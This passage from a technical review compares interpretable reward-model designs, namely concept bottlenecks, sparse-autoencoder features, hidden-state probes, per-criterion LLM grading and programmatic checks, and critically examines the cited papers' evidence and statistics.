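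Concept labels are expensive if people provide them, so Laguna and colleagues also studied which ones to collect. In each round, their procedure picks combinations of a response pair and a concept, obtains those labels and trains the model again. The best rule for picking them was expected information gain, which favours labels that would settle a disagreement between plausible versions of the model. If $p$ is one version's probability that the first response is more coherent, the gain from a coherence label is

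$$\text{EIG} = H\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big],$$

the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain zero or negative.) If every version gives a probability of 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero, because all versions agree that the pair is a toss-up. If half of them give 10% and half give 90%, the average is still 50%, but each version's own entropy is only 0.47 bits. The gain is then 0.53 bits, and the label would show which half is right.

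In experiments with five random seeds, concept accuracy rose fastest with this rule. Picking the concepts with the most uncertain predictions was much less effective. Preference accuracy was about the same under every rule. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the accuracies.

The preference results are hard to interpret because no person chose between the responses. Laguna and colleagues computed each preference label as a linear combination of GPT-4o's ten concept ratings, "to ensure the ultimate reward model remains interpretable". The ten concepts therefore explain every preference by construction, and the experiment can't show whether they would explain people's choices. However, because the true weights are known, comparing them with the weights the model learned would be an unusually direct test of premise 4, that the weights express importance. Laguna and colleagues don't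 report this comparison.

Preference accuracy did not improve along with concept accuracy, which is also a little worrying. If preferences depend only on the concepts, a model that predicts the concepts better should usually predict preferences better too. Errors on different concepts may cancel out in the sum. There may also be leakage, where the scores contain the information needed to predict the preference, but under the wrong names. Training on preferences and concepts together, as Laguna and colleagues did, makes leakage possible.

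They acknowledge that concept bottlenecks can leak but do not measure the leakage. Some measures would fail on their data. For example, the predicted concepts can't add any information about the preference once all ten of GPT-4o's ratings are known, because those ratings determine the preference. One would have to measure leakage for a single concept at a time. Concept accuracy is not a substitute, since a score that had learned only general quality could do well on it. Accuracy on pairs where the less coherent response is preferred would be more informative.

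Extra concept labels hardly helped with hidden states from Llama 3 8B, because they already correlated strongly with the concepts. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had seen UltraFeedback during its training. Llama 3 may simply be better than Llama 2 at representing the concepts, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Sparse features instead of named scores

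Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object that named dimensions "remain opaque at the feature level". A high correctness score doesn't show what in the text made it high. Ratings on many attributes are also expensive. Their model, SARM, needs only pairwise choices, and it obtains its parts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features:

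$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b.$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. For Llama 3 8B, whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers, there are 65,536 features. TopK keeps the 192 largest values and sets the others to zero. This limit on active features is meant to make each one stand for one recognisable thing.

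Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 50 million sequences of web text, using hidden states from the middle layer of the language model. They then removed the layers above it, froze the encoder, and put a linear output on top. The reward is

$$R = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

They trained the output weights and the remaining layers of the language model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

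SARM's reward is an exact sum, like ArmoRM's, but its terms are harder to regroup. Any invertible mixture of ArmoRM's 19 scores gives another list of 19 scores that can produce the same rewards. Mixing SARM's features would usually leave far more than 192 active, so sparsity rules out most alternatives. Sparsity doesn't guarantee a unique list, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start would show how stable the features are.

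To name the features, the researchers ran SARM on RM-Bench, collected the passages that activated each feature, and asked GPT-4o what the passages had in common. The paper gives these examples.

| GPT-4o's name | Weight in the reward | One passage that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A calculation that ends in a boxed answer |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An invitation to ask further questions |
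| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | Advice to live frugally and use aliases |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | An advertisement for credit card theft |

Two of these passages don't fit their features' names. Chatbots often end answers by inviting further questions, which has little to do with ethics, and advice to live frugally isn't derogatory. A feature named "Profanity" is active on the sentence "I made a decision to stop cussing." It may represent swearing as a topic, in which case a response that helps someone stop swearing would activate it much as a response that swears would.

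The doubt that Zhang, Shi and colleagues raise about attribute scores therefore also applies to automatic names. ArmoRM's developers fitted scores to names they had already chosen, whereas SARM's developers named scores after finding them, but in both cases the name has to predict how the score behaves on new text. To test this, one could give people a feature's name and some new passages, ask them which passages should activate the feature, and compare their answers with the activations. The test should include passages that the name covers but GPT-4o never saw, because a name based only on active passages can't show what the feature misses. SARM has an advantage because it is easier to agree on whether a passage contains profanity than on whether it is helpful.

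The training procedure is another reason to check the feature names. Preference training freezes the encoder but updates the layers below it, which changes the hidden states the encoder receives. This could make several features respond to general quality, as can happen when attribute heads are trained together with a preference score. GPT-4o names the features after this training, which is the right order. But each feature is expected to have one meaning because of the autoencoder's original training on web text, and the changed hidden states may no longer fit that training.

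To test whether the features can be used to control the reward, Zhang, Shi and colleagues picked the feature most strongly associated with safe responses in RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in RewardBench 2. Rewards rose clearly for the chosen responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for the other responses. They conclude that the features are "causally controllable".

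Part of this result is arithmetic. Multiplying the weight by $m$ changes a response's reward by exactly

$$\Delta R = (m-1)\,w_i z_i,$$

whatever feature $i$ represents. What the experiment does show is where the feature is active. The responses that hardly changed include the rejected responses to safety prompts, so the feature isn't just a detector of dangerous topics. This is reasonable support for the name. But the feature could still be responding to the wording of refusals, and safety itself might not affect it. Rewriting a refusal as an equally safe answer without the usual apology would help to tell, and would come closer to testing premise 5, which concerns changes to the text.

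SARM loses little accuracy by being built this way. The version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM and 71.8 for Skywork's single-score 8B model, though the two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised one lowered the score to 68.4. Zhang, Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that SARM uses interpretable features. The drop does show that the trained features are useful, but the random version still beat ArmoRM, so a good score is weak evidence that people can interpret the parts of a reward model.

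An explanation in terms of these features can also be very long. Each response may have 192 active features, so comparing two responses can involve up to 384. Some will have no name, because they were active too rarely for GPT-4o to describe them.

### Probing the hidden state

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, test what an existing reward model's hidden state contains. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes. For each of these six dimensions, they freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from the final hidden state. The easier version of the benchmark has two labels per dimension, such as harmful and harmless, and the harder version has three.

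A probe is very similar to one of ArmoRM's heads, and for five dimensions both are trained on the same ratings. The probe tests a condition for premise 2, because no linear head can measure correctness well if people's correctness ratings can't be predicted from the hidden state.

| Dimension | ArmoRM | FsfairX (ArmoRM's backbone) | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 83.2% | 83.2% | 77.1% |
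| Helpfulness | 67.5% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Correctness | 69.8% | 69.8% | 61.8% |
| Coherence | 68.8% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| Complexity | 90.7% | 90.8% | 87.6% |
| Verbosity | 79.3% | 79.5% | 78.3% |

These figures, from the easier version, make the probes look better than they are. In the training data, 87% of responses are labeled "basic" for complexity and 75% are labeled "succinct" for verbosity. Eleven of the models that Huo and colleagues tested have exactly 90.9% accuracy on complexity, and seven have exactly 82.2% on verbosity. So many models are unlikely to get identical results unless their probes gave almost every response the same label. If so, ArmoRM's probes do worse than always answering "basic" for complexity and "succinct" for verbosity. The probes may also be undertrained, since each gets only one pass through its data, in about 100 updates. Harmlessness is a better test because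 its classes are nearly balanced, and the probes clearly detect some information about it.

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the reward depends on what the probe finds. Suppose the hidden state encodes verbosity along a direction $p$, and the reward is $v^{\top}h$. Moving the hidden state by an amount $\delta$ along $p$ changes the reward by

$$\Delta R = v^{\top}(h + \delta p) - v^{\top}h = \delta\, v^{\top}p.$$

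If $v^{\top}p = 0$, the reward doesn't change, however accurately a probe can read verbosity. Llama 3 8B Instruct is an extreme example. According to one of the paper's captions, it had no preference training, although the main text describes the baselines differently. If the caption is right, a probe can read harmlessness with 77% accuracy from a model that computes no reward.

ArmoRM's frozen backbone is FsfairX, so the two have the same hidden states, and their results on the harder version of MRMBench are identical in all six dimensions. They still have different rewards and different scores on RewardBench. MRMBench can't explain these differences because they arise after the hidden state.

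Huo and colleagues also propose inference-time probing, a way to explain individual rewards. For each dimension, they group rated responses by label and average the hidden states in each group. They then measure the distance from a new response's hidden state to each average, and interpret a small distance as a sign that the reward relies on that dimension. In their example, the hidden state for a prompt asking how to make a pipe bomb is close to the harmlessness averages.

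This inference has the same problem as the probes. The distances don't involve the reward's weights, so flipping the sign of every weight would reverse the model's preferences but leave the explanation unchanged. Topic is also a simpler explanation for the pipe bomb example. The harmlessness averages come from a safety dataset, whereas the other five come from HelpSteer, so any prompt about bombs is likely to be closer to the safety data.

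Huo and colleagues also used the distances when they trained a language model with a reward model's scores, discarding responses that were far from all the averages. The resulting model's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. They suggest that the reward is unreliable when it isn't based on any known dimension.

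One of their additional tests points to a different reason. It used only one average per dimension, combining responses with high and low ratings, so the ratings no longer mattered. Yet the win rate was 63.0%, against 63.5% with two averages and 57.4% for ordinary training. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding responses unlike the rated data. It is sensible to distrust the reward for such a response, but its being unlike the data doesn't explain why the reward model scored it as it did.

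### Grading each criterion in a separate request

ArmoRM's 19 scores come from a single hidden state. A developer could instead ask a language model about each attribute separately and add up the grades. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with language models, does this by default, because a model that grades several qualities together tends to blend the grades. Grading separately is meant to support premise 3, that a score measures little besides its attribute.

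The best evidence that it helps is still Sunkavalli's experiment with essays, in which separate requests roughly halved the residual correlation between grades, from 0.31 to 0.16. The result came from a test added after the study's registered plan. It also depends on the separate grades being no noisier than the joint ones. If separate requests had left the halo unchanged but doubled the residual variance with random errors, the correlation would also have halved:

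$$\frac{C}{V} = 0.31 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{C}{2V} = 0.155,$$

where $C$ is the residual covariance between two grades and $V$ is the residual variance of each. Comparing the separate and joint grades with human grades on each competency would rule this out.

Making grades more distinct does not necessarily make them more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models grade nine sets of material, both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. On all seven sets that use graded scales, the models agreed with each other more than with human labels, whichever way they graded. Using a different model for each criterion may not make the errors independent. When Jev, the classifier they tested, was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

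A grade from a separate request can still depend on things that have nothing to do with the criterion. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5, and left the descriptions unchanged. They converted the new grades back and compared them with the originals. Because models don't always repeat their own grades, they measured the effect as

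$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}},$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the agreement between two runs with the normal scale and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the agreement between the normal and reversed scales. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated 90.1% of its grades under the normal scale but only 65.2% after the reversal. Across seven models and five benchmarks, $\Delta$ was positive in 34 of 35 combinations. A larger model wasn't necessarily better: Qwen3.5-122B had larger deficits than its 27-billion-parameter counterpart on four of the five benchmarks.

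Averaging the grades from both scales improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though mostly by small amounts. It also doubles the number of requests, which is already large. ArmoRM computes all its scores in one pass, while scoring 19 attributes separately for a million response pairs would take 38 million requests. At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch paid per judgement, that would cost about $14,000 with the cheapest of their three models and $155,000 with the most expensive. Reusing the shared part of the prompt reduces the cost somewhat. In their tests, the lowest cost with separate requests was only about 1.8 times the lowest cost with whole rubrics.

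Adding criteria doesn't always help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites research in which detailed rubrics improved grading on reasoning tasks but made it worse on coding tasks when some of the criteria were irrelevant. Irrelevant criteria may also be a problem for ArmoRM, which gave code complexity a large coefficient on a request for synonyms.

### Replacing a score with a program

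For some attributes, a program can replace the predicted score. It can count words, run code against tests, or check whether an answer has the requested format. A word count doesn't change when the tone becomes more confident, so premises 2 and 3 hold by construction for the quantity the program measures. Current reward models could benefit from such checks. In the results that Zhang, Shi and colleagues collected on RewardBench 2, every system scored between 33 and 47 in the category for precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. A short program can check many of these instructions exactly.

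Kim and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that checkable criteria are more robust. For six of their seven models, reversing the scale had the least effect on the grade for consistency, meaning whether the source text supports a summary's claims. It affected coherence and relevance more. Kim and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that a criterion is more stable when the model can compare the response with something outside it. However, GPT-5.4 was least stable on consistency, and on another benchmark safety grades were among the most affected even though the safety criteria were fairly explicit. Language models made all these judgements, so the results don't show how much a program would improve them.

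The main drawback is that a program usually measures something narrower than the attribute it replaces. HelpSteer rates verbosity relative to the prompt, but a word count measures only the length of the response. Code can pass its tests and still contain errors they don't cover. Calling the result "tests passed" instead of "correctness" avoids most of this problem.

Adding a word count to ArmoRM also wouldn't stop padding from raising the helpfulness score. And the developer would have to choose or learn a coefficient for the word count, which raises the same questions about importance as any other weight.

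### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it mainly supports | Main result | Most useful missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Each score measures its attribute | Concept accuracy rises fastest with labels chosen by information gain | Measure leakage, using preferences that people expressed |
| Sparse autoencoder | Narrower parts that are harder to regroup | 73.6 on RewardBench 2; changing one weight mostly affects safe responses | Predict activations on new text from the names |
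| Probes of the hidden state | The information needed for a score is present | 83.2% on harmlessness for ArmoRM | Remove what a probe finds and recompute the reward |
| Separate requests | Each score measures little else | Residual correlation falls from 0.31 to 0.16 | Compare joint and separate grades with human grades on each criterion |
| Programs | A narrow quantity is measured exactly | Indirect evidence from more stable consistency grades | Check whether the remaining scores still respond to the same quantity |
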